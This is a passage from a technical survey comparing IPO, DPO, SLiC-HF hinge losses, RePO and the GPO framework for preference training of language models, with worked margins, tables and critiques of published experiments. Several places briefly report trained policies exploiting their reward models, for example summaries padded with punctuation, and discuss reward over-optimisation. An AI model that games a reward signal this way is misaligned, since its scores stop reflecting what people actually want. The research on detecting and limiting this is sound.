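Azar and colleagues tested the losses on bandit problems, which have no prompt and only a few possible actions. With three actions, the whole policy is a softmax over three numbers. They trained it for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.01, on batches of nine pairs sampled with replacement. They repeated each run with 10 random seeds and several values of τ.

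In the first dataset, y_a beats y_b, y_b beats y_c, and y_a beats y_c, once each. The DPO policy always converged to y_a, whatever the regularisation strength. The IPO policy kept some probability on the other actions when τ was large. Assuming a uniform reference model, setting the gradient of the IPO loss to zero shows that the probabilities of y_a, y_b and y_c should converge to 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 for τ = 1, and to 0.96, 0.03 and 0.001 for τ = 0.1.

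The margins in this solution show the reversed push. For τ = 1, the target is 0.5 for every pair, but the margin between y_a and y_c must equal the sum of the other two, so the three margins can't all be 0.5. The loss is lowest when the margin is 0.33 for each neighbouring pair and 0.67 for y_a and y_c. At that point, it still pushes the neighbouring actions apart, because their margins are below the target, and pulls y_a and y_c together, because theirs is above it.

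Three comparisons could also have formed a cycle, in which y_c beats y_a, but Azar and colleagues focused on the ordering. With a cycle, the DPO and IPO losses would both be lowest at the reference probabilities. DPO's collapse in the first experiment therefore depends on one action never losing.

The second experiment is meant to show what happens to an action that never wins. Azar and colleagues report that the reference model had no effect on the DPO policy at any τ, while IPO reduced the action's probability by an amount that depended on τ. The dataset as printed can't produce this result. It contains one win for y_a over y_b, one win for y_b over y_a, and no comparisons involving y_c. Both losses therefore depend only on the difference between the logits of y_a and y_b, and the gradient for y_c's logit is zero. The two comparisons also cancel out, so a policy that starts at the reference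 model is already at the minimum of either loss. Random batches would make the logits of y_a and y_b fluctuate, but wouldn't drive any action's probability to zero.

The preprint contains the same dataset, which rules out a late typesetting error. The description mentions two observed preferences and no comparison between y_a and y_c. A dataset in which y_a beats y_b and y_b beats y_c would fit that description, but neither version confirms this. The general claim holds without the experiment, because an action that appears only as the loser has no finite optimal logit under DPO. But the plotted curves are not evidence about actions absent from the dataset.

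The conference version adds a run with four actions. Each entry below is the probability that the row's action beats the column's action. The last column is the row's average, which is the win rate against a uniform μ.

| | y_1 | y_2 | y_3 | y_4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y_1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| y_2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| y_3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
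| y_4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The first three actions form a cycle, and y_4 beats each of them three times out of four. At τ = 0.1, Azar and colleagues found that IPO favoured y_4 and DPO favoured y_1, which they attribute to the 0.99 in the first row. They also report that stronger regularisation kept the IPO policy, but not the DPO policy, near the uniform reference model.

The printed probabilities support the IPO result but not the DPO one. If all pairs are equally common, the DPO loss is lowest when the fitted Bradley–Terry model predicts the right average win rate for every action. The action with the highest average win rate, y_4, then has the highest reward, about 0.85 above that of y_1. At β = 0.1, the exact DPO optimum gives y_4 more than 99.9 per cent of the probability. At β = 10, it gives y_4 only 27 per cent, close to the uniform 25 per cent, because none of the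 preferences is certain. Azar and colleagues don't describe how they sampled comparisons for this run. Uneven or very limited sampling might explain the discrepancy, but without those details the run is weak evidence that the two losses favour different responses.

The choice of μ can change which response IPO favours. If y_2 made up 70 per cent of the opposing responses and each of the others made up 10 per cent, y_1 would have a win rate of 0.79 and y_4 a win rate of 0.73, so the IPO optimum would favour y_1. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO for its theory because the formula for the optimum separates the effect of the sampling distribution from that of the reference model.

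### What a fixed margin leaves free

Azar and colleagues prove that the IPO loss has a single minimum if μ covers every response that the reference model can produce. In that case, the loss is a quadratic function of the logits that curves upward in every direction except one. The exception is adding the same amount to every logit, which doesn't change the probabilities.

An appendix to the same paper gives an example without coverage, in which the reference model assigns equal probability to y_1, y_2 and y_3 but the data contain only y_1 and y_2. The loss then fixes only the ratio of y_1's probability to y_2's. If everyone prefers y_1 and τ is 1, that ratio has to be e^0.5, or about 1.65, and all three policies below are optimal.

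| | y_1 | y_2 | y_3 | Margin ρ | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| Policy 2 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 1.55 |
| Policy 3 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.16 |

A typical preference dataset contains only two of the possible responses to a prompt, so the margin between them can equal its target while the rest of the distribution becomes flatter or more concentrated. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) also points out that IPO keeps the ratio of the two responses' probabilities near its reference value but doesn't keep each probability near its own. Both can fall together, so IPO doesn't rule out likelihood displacement.

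Calandriello and colleagues recommend either regularising towards the reference model or training on text close to what the policy currently generates, to keep the policy from drifting towards responses outside the data.

### IPO on language models

The original IPO experiments did not involve a language model. At Google DeepMind, Calandriello and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first paper, trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise articles, using online versions of IPO, DPO and a hinge loss. In these versions, the policy writes two new summaries for each prompt, and a separate preference model estimates the probability p that the first is better. The loss counts the pair twice, with the first summary as the preferred one at weight p and the second as the preferred one at weight 1 − p.

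After choosing the best setting and checkpoint for each method, they trained each with three seeds and used Google's PaLM 2 model to compare the summaries. IPO's summaries won 61 per cent of comparisons with DPO's, 61 per cent with the hinge loss's and 79 per cent with those from a reinforcement-learning baseline. The standard deviations were between 1 and 4 percentage points.

These results are encouraging for IPO, but they don't test the argument about overconfident labels. The preference model supplies probabilities, so DPO also has a finite optimal margin here unless those probabilities are 0 or 1.

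Calandriello and colleagues also varied τ. IPO and DPO behaved similarly at small values, but IPO's win rate fell much faster at large ones, which they interpret as stronger regularisation. Part of this difference arises because τ and β are scaled differently. For a pair that 75 per cent of people agree on, the optimal margin is 1.10/β under DPO but only 0.25/τ under IPO. When β and τ are equal, IPO's optimal margin is always at most a quarter of DPO's.

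Sampling from the current policy also changes what IPO optimises, because each response is now compared with others from the same policy. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that if two copies of the policy compete, neither can do better, after counting the KL penalty, by changing alone. A variant called IPO-MD samples from a mixture of the policy and the reference model, and it performed about as well as online IPO in the summarisation test.

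### Summed or averaged log-probabilities

Anyone applying IPO to text has to decide whether ρ uses summed or averaged log-probabilities. The derivation concerns the probability of a whole response, which implies sums. However, an earlier version of Hugging Face's documentation says that the IPO loss, unlike DPO's, uses averages "as per the paper". *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2024), which Azar co-wrote, points out that the IPO paper never discussed averaging, although Hugging Face's code does it.

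The decision matters more for IPO than for DPO because IPO has a fixed target. For τ = 0.1, the target is 5. With sums, two 200-token responses reach it after a relative change of 0.025 nats per token. With averages, they need a change of 5 nats per token, or 1,000 nats in total. Few training runs would get that far, so the push would never reverse and the loss would lose the feature that distinguishes it from DPO. (The earlier documentation describes β, its name for τ, as the reciprocal of the target gap, but the formula gives half the reciprocal.)

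Grinsztajn and colleagues also show that averaging can follow from a different but still principled objective, which applies the KL-regularised solution to length-normalised probabilities and then reverses the normalisation. As a result, a long response's log-probability can move further from its reference value than a short one's.

One experiment compared both versions of DPO and IPO on Reddit summaries, using a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. A reward model labelled the training pairs and scored the results. IPO worked best at a setting of 0.01 when summing over tokens and 0.3 when averaging over them. These settings correspond to targets of 50 nats per response and 1.7 nats per token, which are similar for summaries of 35 to 70 tokens.

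For both DPO and IPO, averaging made the reward rise more slowly at first, then reach a higher peak before settling at a similar level. In the first one and a half passes through the data, the averaged versions also had higher rewards for summaries of the same length. By the end of the second pass, all four methods were exploiting the reward model. The averaged versions did so more, producing summaries that ended in long runs of punctuation. The same model provided both the labels and the scores, so the higher rewards don't show that people would have preferred the summaries.

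Hugging Face's current *DPO Trainer* page still lists IPO as an option, with the DPO loss as the default. Its entry on IPO doesn't mention averaging, so a published value of τ is hard to interpret unless the researchers state which version they used.

### Later uses

Recent work has used IPO mostly because its reward is bounded and it does not depend on the Bradley–Terry model. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) builds a safety-training method on IPO-MD, on the grounds that DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit and can overwhelm the KL penalty. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) presents IPO as ordinary KL-regularised RLHF in which the reward is the probability that a response is preferred to one from the reference model.

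*Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) extends IPO to problems with constraints. It proves guarantees for finite datasets and introduces a second algorithm, O-PD-IPO, whose guarantees do not require the data to cover the possible responses.

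## Hinge losses: SLiC-HF and the variants that share its name

The IPO loss pushes a margin back once it has passed the target. A hinge loss also has a target, but beyond it the loss is zero and the pair no longer contributes to its gradient. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) applied a hinge loss to human preference data in the same month that DPO appeared. Several losses are now called "hinge" or "SLiC", and they differ mainly in what, if anything, keeps the policy near its starting point.

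### The original loss

Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) began as a way to make a model give higher probability to outputs that resembled a human-written text. Zhao and colleagues replaced resemblance with human preference. Their loss is

L = max(0, δ − [log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)]) − λ log π(y_ref|x)

The first term depends on the raw margin and is zero once that margin reaches δ. The second, weighted by λ, is the ordinary supervised cross-entropy loss on a target text y_ref. This target is either the human-written answer from the supervised data or the best of several answers sampled from the supervised model before preference training. Despite its subscript, y_ref does not come from a reference model in the DPO sense.

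Neither term contains a reference model, so only continued supervised training limits how far the policy moves. Zhao and colleagues say that the cross-entropy term keeps the policy close to the supervised model, much as the KL penalty does in RLHF, but without an extra copy of the weights. They also say that the earlier SLiC work tried a KL term, which performed similarly. That work ranked outputs by their similarity to a human-written text, so the comparison is weak evidence about training on human preferences. It also doesn't show that the two terms have the same effect on the spread of probability.

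The memory saving was large compared with PPO, which kept four models of the same size in memory, but it is smaller compared with DPO. DPO needs two models, and Hugging Face's trainer can compute the reference model's log-probabilities before training starts, so the reference model doesn't have to stay in memory.

The two kinds of anchor also penalise different things. If the target texts follow a distribution q, the average cross-entropy equals KL(q ‖ π) plus a constant, so it penalises a policy that gives too little probability to the target texts, while the RLHF penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), penalises a policy that generates text that is unlikely under the reference model. The distribution q matches the reference model only if the target texts are sampled from that model.

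### A constant push, then only the cross-entropy term

While the margin is below δ, the gradient of the loss is

∇L = −[∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)] − λ∇log π(y_ref|x)

Above δ, only the last term remains. Below δ, the push on a pair is equally strong at every margin, whether 0.9 or −50. If the cross-entropy term or an update from another pair takes the margin back below δ, the push resumes at full strength.

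Because the margin is raw, pairs start at different distances from the target. With δ = 1, a pair with a raw margin of −4 starts 5 nats below the target, while a pair at +4 contributes nothing to the loss. Length strongly affects the margin if the log-probabilities are sums. If the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one 100, both averaging −0.5 nats per token, the margin starts 51 nats below the target. If the shorter response were chosen instead, the loss would be zero from the start.

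The regulariser's effect also depends on its target text. Some later descriptions use the chosen response as the target. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025), for example, is a thesis that describes the regulariser as a supervised loss on the better response. The two-response example from the IPO analysis shows the effect of this choice. In that example, everyone prefers y_1, the policy initially gives each response a probability of 0.5, and δ is 1.

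| Target text for the cross-entropy term | λ | π(y_1) | π(y_2) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.84 |
| Samples from the starting model | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.84 |
| Samples from the starting model | 10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Chosen response | Any above 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The hinge alone stops when y_1 is e times as likely as y_2. Adding a cross-entropy term on samples from the starting model doesn't change that ratio until λ exceeds about 4.3, because a weaker pull can't overcome the hinge's constant push. If the term's target is the chosen response instead, it keeps raising the probability of y_1 after the hinge has switched off, and the optimum has zero entropy, with all the probability on y_1. Real training runs stop long before that point, but the regulariser still concentrates probability instead of keeping it spread out.

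### The 2023 summarisation experiments

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using a T5 policy with 770 million parameters and δ = 1. They compared two sources of pairs. The direct variant used 64,000 existing human comparisons of summaries generated by other models. In the sample-and-rank variant, the supervised model generated eight summaries for each post, and an 11-billion-parameter T5 ranking model, trained on the human comparisons, picked winners and losers in a knockout tournament.

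The same ranking model then judged the results against human-written summaries.

| Method | Win rate (%) | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 45.0 | 23.6 |
| More supervised training on the best of eight summaries | 65.4 | 28.3 |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 82.9 | 41.0 |
| SLiC-HF, sample and rank | 86.2 | 38.0 |

Both SLiC-HF rows use the human-written summaries as target texts. Using the best sampled summary instead made little difference (85.5 per cent for sample and rank).

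In the direct variant, the hinge loss fell as expected, but the length of the summaries kept growing and never stabilised. The 82.9 per cent figure comes from a checkpoint the team selected with the ranking model, before the summaries had grown too long. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the length grew because the pairs were too unlike the policy's own output. The raw margin may also have contributed, since with summed log-probabilities the pairs furthest from the target tend to be those with a long chosen response.

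The ranking model's scores favour SLiC-HF because the same model labelled the sample-and-rank pairs. It also matched human judgements on only 73 per cent of held-out comparisons. The human evaluation is better evidence: on 100 posts, raters picked the SLiC-HF summary as the best of four 73 per cent of the time. Against summaries from a 6-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, SLiC-HF won 66 per cent of comparisons. However, its summaries were longer, at 37 words to 33, and the two models' summaries were rated about equal after controlling for length.

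### Adding the reference model to the margin

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, replaced the raw margin with the reference-adjusted one:

L = max(0, 1 − γρ)

The target for ρ is 1/γ, or 20 nats at the default γ of 0.05. Since ρ starts at zero, every pair now begins at the same distance from the target. The paper describes DPO as logistic regression on preference data and this loss as the matching support vector machine, which uses a hinge in place of the logistic curve.

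The constant 1 is essential. In *Continued musing on DPO*, Cho works through a hinge whose only margin is the reference model's log-ratio, which with equal scaling is max(0, −βρ). This loss is already zero when the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the policy barely changes. Ordinary DPO's push starts at half its maximum strength, so Cho's suggestion that it would also learn very little at first doesn't follow.

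Liu and colleagues also dropped the cross-entropy term, after finding that it barely affected the raw-margin hinge. As the term's weight went from 0 to 500, the win rate judged by a PaLM 2 model stayed between 67.3 and 67.8 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the printed loss, because the hinge's gradient with respect to the margin has a fixed maximum. A weight of 500 on human-written targets should therefore hold the policy very close to the supervised model, which would have a much lower win rate. The appendix does not explain how the two terms were scaled, so the result is weak evidence that the cross-entropy term is unnecessary.

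The main experiment varied the loss and the source of the pairs separately. Some runs used existing human comparisons. For the others, the team sampled 64 responses from the supervised model, kept eight by rejection sampling to approximate draws from the optimal policy, and used a ranking model to label new pairs made from them. The table gives win rates against the supervised target text, again with PaLM 2 as the judge.

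| Loss | Reddit, existing pairs | Reddit, new pairs | Dialogue, existing pairs | Dialogue, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge on the raw margin | 60.5 | 69.3 | 15.7 | 32.6 |
| Hinge on ρ | 66.6 | 70.8 | 22.9 | 38.6 |
| Logistic on ρ (the DPO loss) | 67.7 | 71.9 | 24.0 | 41.0 |

Adding the reference model to the hinge raised the win rate by 1.6 to 7.2 points. Changing the hinge to a logistic curve added another 1.0 to 2.4 points. In these runs, the reference model mattered more than the shape of the loss. On Reddit, the raw-margin hinge also showed signs of reward hacking, as it received the highest scores from the ranking model and the lowest from PaLM 2.

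However, the raw-margin runs are not a fair test of the original SLiC-HF. They had no cross-entropy term, and their default target was 20 nats, where Zhao and colleagues used 1. These choices make the raw-margin hinge about as unrestrained as it can be.

### Three losses under one name

The reference-adjusted hinge is now the usual one in software. The "hinge" option in Hugging Face's DPO trainer implements it, with β as the reciprocal of the target margin, so β = 0.1 means a target of 10 nats. PyTorch's torchtune library has a version based on Hugging Face's code, with the same default β of 0.1. Both libraries include a reference model in the margin and omit the cross-entropy term, the reverse of the 2023 method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents a reference-adjusted hinge under the name SLiC-HF, and *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language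 Model Alignment* (2025) uses "SLiC" for a hinge on normalised likelihoods.

Shi and colleagues used a third version in the experiment that tracked entropy under all three losses. It applies the hinge to the raw margin between averaged log-probabilities, with a target of 1, and adds a second term that compares the chosen response with the reference model.

| Version | Term for the pair | Additional term | What anchors the policy |
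|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Zhao and colleagues | max(0, δ − raw margin) | −λ log π(y_ref) | Supervised training on target texts |
| Reference-adjusted, Liu and colleagues and common software | max(0, 1 − γρ) | None | The reference model's margin on each pair |
| Smoothed penalty, Shi and colleagues | max(0, 1 − raw margin) | α log(1 + exp(1 − r)), where r = log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] | The reference model's probability for the chosen response |

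The anchor in the third version only pushes the chosen response's probability up. The push has a weight of ασ(1 − r), which is 0.95α when r is −2, 0.73α at the reference value and 0.27α when r is 2. It therefore strongly resists a fall in that probability, but continues to raise it past the reference value. The anchor places no restriction on the rejected response or on any other text. Raising α therefore doesn't pull the whole policy towards the reference model the way raising the KL weight in RLHF does.

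The target is also demanding, because a margin of 1 between average log-probabilities means that the geometric mean of the token probabilities must be 2.7 times as high in the chosen response as in the rejected one. For two 200-token responses, that is a gap of 200 nats in total log-probability.

### Hinges with no anchor

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, removed both anchors. RePO applies a hinge to the raw margin M between averaged log-probabilities:

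L = max(0, γ − M)

RePO has no reference model and no cross-entropy term, and the target γ, between 0 and 1, is the only setting specific to its loss. SimPO puts a logistic loss on the same margin, M, and weights each pair by σ(β(γ − M)). As β goes to infinity, these weights become the same as RePO's, so RePO is the limit of SimPO. At β = 10 and γ = 0.4, SimPO's weight is 0.98 for a pair at M = 0 and 0.02 for a pair at M = 0.8, close to RePO's weights of 1 and 0.

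A pair whose margin is beyond the target contributes no gradient, so the hinge effectively filters the data. In a 467-step run with the target γ set to 0.4, the share of pairs beyond the target rose from 48 per cent at step 200 to 58 per cent at step 400. Values of γ in the middle of the range worked best. With a high target, most pairs kept contributing gradient throughout training, the average margin grew and win rates fell. Lowering γ from 1.0 to 0.2 during training worked better than keeping it fixed.

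With Llama 3 8B, RePO had a length-controlled win rate of 46.7 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to open-ended instructions. SimPO had 43.8 per cent, DPO 40.2 and SLiC-HF 26.9. RePO and SLiC-HF both use a hinge on a raw margin, so the 20-point gap between them can't come from the hinge. Wu and colleagues write the SLiC-HF loss with summed log-probabilities and with the chosen response as the target text. Either the summing or the choice of target could explain the gap, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

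Wu and colleagues also applied their hinge loss to DPO's reference-adjusted margin, which raised the length-controlled win rate from 48.2 to 50.3 per cent for a Llama 3 model and from 70.4 to 73.8 per cent for Gemma 2. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) reports a gain of 1.35 points from the same change to DPO, but only 0.2 points without length control. Liu and colleagues, however, had found the logistic loss slightly better. When the margin is the same, switching between hinge and logistic loss seems to change the win rate by a few points at most, in either direction.

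RePO has no anchor, so it depends on the hinge switching off and on training ending early. Wu and colleagues propose monitoring over-optimisation with the average margin, which takes less compute than KL divergence and tracked win rates in their runs. But the margin doesn't measure likelihood displacement or changes outside the pair. *SLIME* (2026) keeps the reference-free margin but adds a term that supports the likelihood of the chosen response and another that stops token probabilities in the rejected response from falling too far. It outperformed DPO and SimPO on two benchmarks with models of 3 to 4 billion parameters.

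### Fitting a known distribution

Language-model experiments can't show how closely a trained policy matches the distribution behind the preferences, because nobody knows that distribution. Dumoulin and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the distribution themselves. The outcomes were numbers between −10 and 10, and the target distribution put 40 per cent of its probability in a narrow peak at −2.5 and 60 per cent in a broad peak at 2.5. A simulated annotator that followed the Bradley–Terry model compared numbers drawn uniformly from the range. The trained model was a small neural network whose initial distribution was a wide bell curve centred on zero.

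They fitted the direct form of SLiC-HF with five values of δ from 0 to 2, each with λ at 0 and at 1. There was no supervised dataset, so they used samples from the starting model as target texts. They also fitted IPO with τ at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.

Changing δ smoothed the fitted distribution unevenly. Increasing λ pulled it towards the starting model, and τ had a similar effect in IPO. Dumoulin and colleagues attribute the uneven smoothing to δ limiting the difference in log-probability between any two outcomes.

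For example, suppose a share p of annotators prefers y_1 in a single pair, with p between 0.5 and 1, and the data include all their votes. Widening the margin towards δ lowers the average hinge loss, because more votes favour y_1. Once the margin passes δ, the majority's loss stays at zero while the minority's keeps growing. The average loss is therefore lowest at a margin of δ, whatever the size of the majority.

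| Share who prefer y_1 | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, τ = 1 | Hinge on the raw margin, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.45 | 1 |

The DPO and IPO margins (here ρ) grow with the strength of the preference, while the hinge margin depends only on which side has the majority. The hinge loss therefore compresses large differences in density and exaggerates small ones. At δ = 0, a flat distribution has zero loss, even though the target has two clear peaks.

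However, δ is not a strict limit on log-probability differences. If everyone prefers A to B and B to C, the hinge loss is zero only when A's log-probability exceeds B's by at least δ and B's exceeds C's by at least δ, so A's must exceed C's by at least 2δ. δ is therefore the maximum difference only for pairs on which annotators disagree, and becomes the minimum when they are unanimous. Preference datasets with one label per pair mostly resemble the unanimous case, so the hinge does not stop the policy from becoming more concentrated than δ alone would suggest.

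The pairs in this experiment covered the whole range of outcomes, so the distortions come from the losses and their anchors, not from gaps in the data.

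## The three losses on one scale: margins, KL divergence and performance

A DPO run at β = 0.1 and an IPO run at τ = 0.1 restrain the policy by different amounts, so comparing the raw settings is no guide to which loss keeps a model closer to its starting point. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, put DPO, IPO and the hinge loss into one form:

L = E[f(βρ)]

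Here f is a fixed function, β is the strength setting and ρ is the reference-adjusted margin. The scaled margin is v = βρ. DPO uses the logistic loss for f, IPO uses (v − 1)², and the hinge loss uses max(0, 1 − v). This version of the hinge loss includes a reference model and omits the supervised term of the original SLiC-HF.

On this scale the IPO loss is lowest at ρ = 1/β. In the original formula the minimum is at 1/(2τ), so β = 2τ, and a run at τ = 0.1 counts as β = 0.2. (The two formulas also differ by a factor of β², which rescales the gradient but leaves the minimum where it was.)

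Since DPO's loss is already a classification loss, f can be any standard one. Tang and colleagues prove that the policy minimising the resulting loss is also the best KL-regularised policy for the reward function that minimises the same f. Choosing a different f therefore amounts to choosing a different reward model. Textbooks contain many other classification losses, three of which gave new preference-training methods.

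| Loss | f(v) | Slope at v = 0 | Slope at v = 1 | Slope at v = 3 | Curvature ÷ slope at 0 (absolute value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−v)) | −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| Squared (IPO) | (v − 1)² | −2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − v) | −1 | jumps from −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | e^(−v) | −1 | −0.37 | −0.05 | 1 |
| Truncated squared | max(0, 1 − v)² | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
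| Savage | 1/(1 + e^v)² | −0.25 | −0.11 | −0.004 | 0.5 |

A negative slope means training widens the margin. For the logistic, exponential and Savage losses, the slope shrinks but stays negative at every margin. The hinge and truncated squared losses go flat at v = 1, and only the plain squared loss turns upward, so training reduces large margins. Tang and colleagues present all six losses as convex, but the Savage loss is not. It flattens out for badly misranked pairs, which helps to explain its reputation for tolerating wrong labels.

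### The best margin at each level of agreement

When annotators disagree and a share p of them, above one half, prefers the chosen response, the best margins worked out earlier are, on the common scale, log(p/(1 − p)) for DPO, 2p − 1 for IPO and 1 for the hinge. The table converts these margins into probabilities for a prompt with two possible responses, β = 1 and a reference model that gives each response 0.5. The figures are calculated from the formulas, not measured in experiments, and Tang and colleagues do not give them.

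| | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.99 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO: margin | 0.41 | 1.39 | 4.60 | ∞ |
| DPO: probability of the chosen response | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1 |
| DPO: entropy (bits) | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0 |
| IPO: margin | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1 |
| IPO: probability of the chosen response | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| IPO: entropy (bits) | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Hinge: margin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |
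| Hinge: probability of the chosen response | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 or more |
| Hinge: entropy (bits) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 or less |

With these settings, DPO reproduces the annotators' proportions. IPO stays closer to the reference model at every level of agreement. The hinge loss concentrates probability more than DPO does when annotators are closely divided and less when they largely agree, with the crossover at p = 0.73. At p = 1, the hinge loss is zero for any margin of at least 1, so it does not push a policy that starts at the reference model much beyond that margin.

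A lower β magnifies these differences. At β = 0.1 all the margins are ten times as large. For a pair that splits annotators 60 to 40, the entropy falls to 0.53 bits under IPO, 0.12 under DPO and less than 0.001 under the hinge, which leaves the model almost certain to favour the majority's choice.

Retuning β can make two of the losses agree at one value of p but not at every value. When p is 0.8, IPO with β = 0.43 gives the chosen response a probability of 0.80, as does DPO with β = 1. At p = 0.99, the same settings give 0.91 for IPO and 0.99 for DPO, leaving 0.45 and 0.08 bits of entropy respectively. If β is chosen to match the typical pair, the remaining difference between DPO and IPO is on pairs where nearly everyone agrees.

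All three losses add a margin to the one the reference model already has, which doesn't show in this example because its reference model is even-handed. Suppose instead that the reference model gives the two responses 0.8 and 0.2, and 80 per cent of people prefer the first. The reference model already matches people's preferences, but at β = 1 the best policy gives the first response 0.94 under DPO, 0.92 under the hinge and 0.88 under IPO. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a general version of this for a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO. Under mild assumptions, if training brings the policy closer to people's preferences on prompts where the reference model was wrong, it must also move the policy away from them on prompts where the reference model was right. This happens because the same β applies to every prompt, however good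 the reference model is on that prompt.

### The squared penalty near the reference model

None of these losses contains an explicit KL term, so it is worth asking where their pull towards the reference model comes from. Tang and colleagues answer with a Taylor expansion around ρ = 0, where training begins:

E[f(βρ)] ≈ f(0) + f′(0) β E[ρ] + ½ f″(0) β² E[ρ²]

Since f′(0) is negative, the second term falls as margins widen, so minimising it trains the model on the preferences. The third term penalises squared margins and is smallest when ρ is zero on every pair, as it is before the first update. The ratio of curvature to slope, in the last column of the table of losses, measures the strength of this penalty relative to the second term.

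The expansion is exact for IPO because its loss is quadratic. For DPO the ratio is one half, so close to the reference model, a DPO run at β behaves like an IPO run at β/2 on the common scale, which is τ = β/4 in IPO's original notation.

The hinge loss has no such penalty. Around v = 0 it is a straight line, so its second derivative is zero and the expansion is 1 − βρ. The reference model sets the starting point of each margin, but the loss does not slow the margin's growth until it reaches the kink at v = 1.

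The quadratic approximation to the DPO loss is close at v = 1, where it gives 0.318 and the true loss is 0.313. At v = 3 the approximation is again 0.318, having passed its minimum at v = 2, while the true loss has fallen to 0.049 and has no minimum. The penalty therefore accounts for DPO's behaviour early in training but not at the large margins where DPO and IPO behave differently. For large margins, Tang and colleagues look at the tail of f. They expect a loss whose slope stays negative to need a higher β for the same restraint, because it restrains the policy only by pushing more and more weakly.

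### Why a penalty on the dataset differs from KL divergence

The squared penalty averages over pairs in the dataset, and the KL penalty in RLHF averages over responses that the policy generates. The two are closer relatives than they look. Suppose both responses in every pair were fresh, independent samples from the current policy. Half the average of ρ² would then be the variance of log(π/π_ref), and a gradient step on it, with the samples held fixed, would go in the same direction as a step on the KL divergence. The reason is that the gradient of log π averages to zero over the policy's own samples, which removes the cross terms between the two responses. (The derivation by Tang and colleagues makes the two gradients equal. It drops a factor of two, which doesn't affect the argument.)

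This connection does not hold for a fixed dataset, because the penalty then depends only on changes to the probabilities of the recorded responses, however rarely the policy now produces them. The policy in the DPO analysis gives two recorded responses a probability of 0.01 each and an unrecorded third 0.98. If the reference model assigns all three equal probability, this policy incurs no penalty, even though its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.99 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three responses.

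Even with broad coverage, reducing the squared penalty may not reduce the KL divergence. Tang and colleagues built a one-dimensional example in which the reference model is a mixture of three bell curves and the policy is the same mixture shifted by a distance c. Both the squared penalty and the KL divergence are zero at c = 0. But when the data come from three narrow peaks in other places, the squared penalty has several other local minima, some far from c = 0. Gradient descent can settle in one of these while the KL divergence stays high. They found such a case within five random attempts.

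Tang and colleagues then tracked the squared penalty and the KL divergence while training T5 models to summarise text. With a large β, the penalty stayed low and the two moved together. With a small β, the penalty grew quickly and the two were much less closely related. Where they moved together, the KL divergence ran from about 0.3 to 32 and the penalty from about 0.03 to 3.2. Tang and colleagues take this as a warning that small changes in the penalty can cause much larger changes in the KL divergence. That is true in absolute terms, but both quantities grew about a hundredfold, so their proportional growth was similar. In practice, it helps that every run starts at the reference model, where the two are most closely linked.

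### Six losses compared

Tang and colleagues first reran the three-action bandit from the IPO analysis, in which one action never loses, with all six losses at β = 1. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses drove the policy to the winning action, while the other three kept it closer to the uniform reference. Solving for the minimum of the squared loss gives final probabilities of 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15, and training with the hinge loss should stop near 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The hinge result is more concentrated because the hinge loss does not pull back the margin between the best and worst actions.

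The larger experiment follows the design of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied ordinary RLHF with a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. This made it possible to measure true quality without paying for human labels, while training against an imperfect copy of the gold-standard model. Tang and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of people to relabel a dataset of summary pairs. They then trained smaller T5 models on the new labels for 20,000 steps with each loss, using a range of β values (0.01 to 100 for DPO). Every 2,000 steps, they used the preference model to compare the policy's summaries with those of a strong fixed opponent, which had been trained directly on the preference model's judgements.

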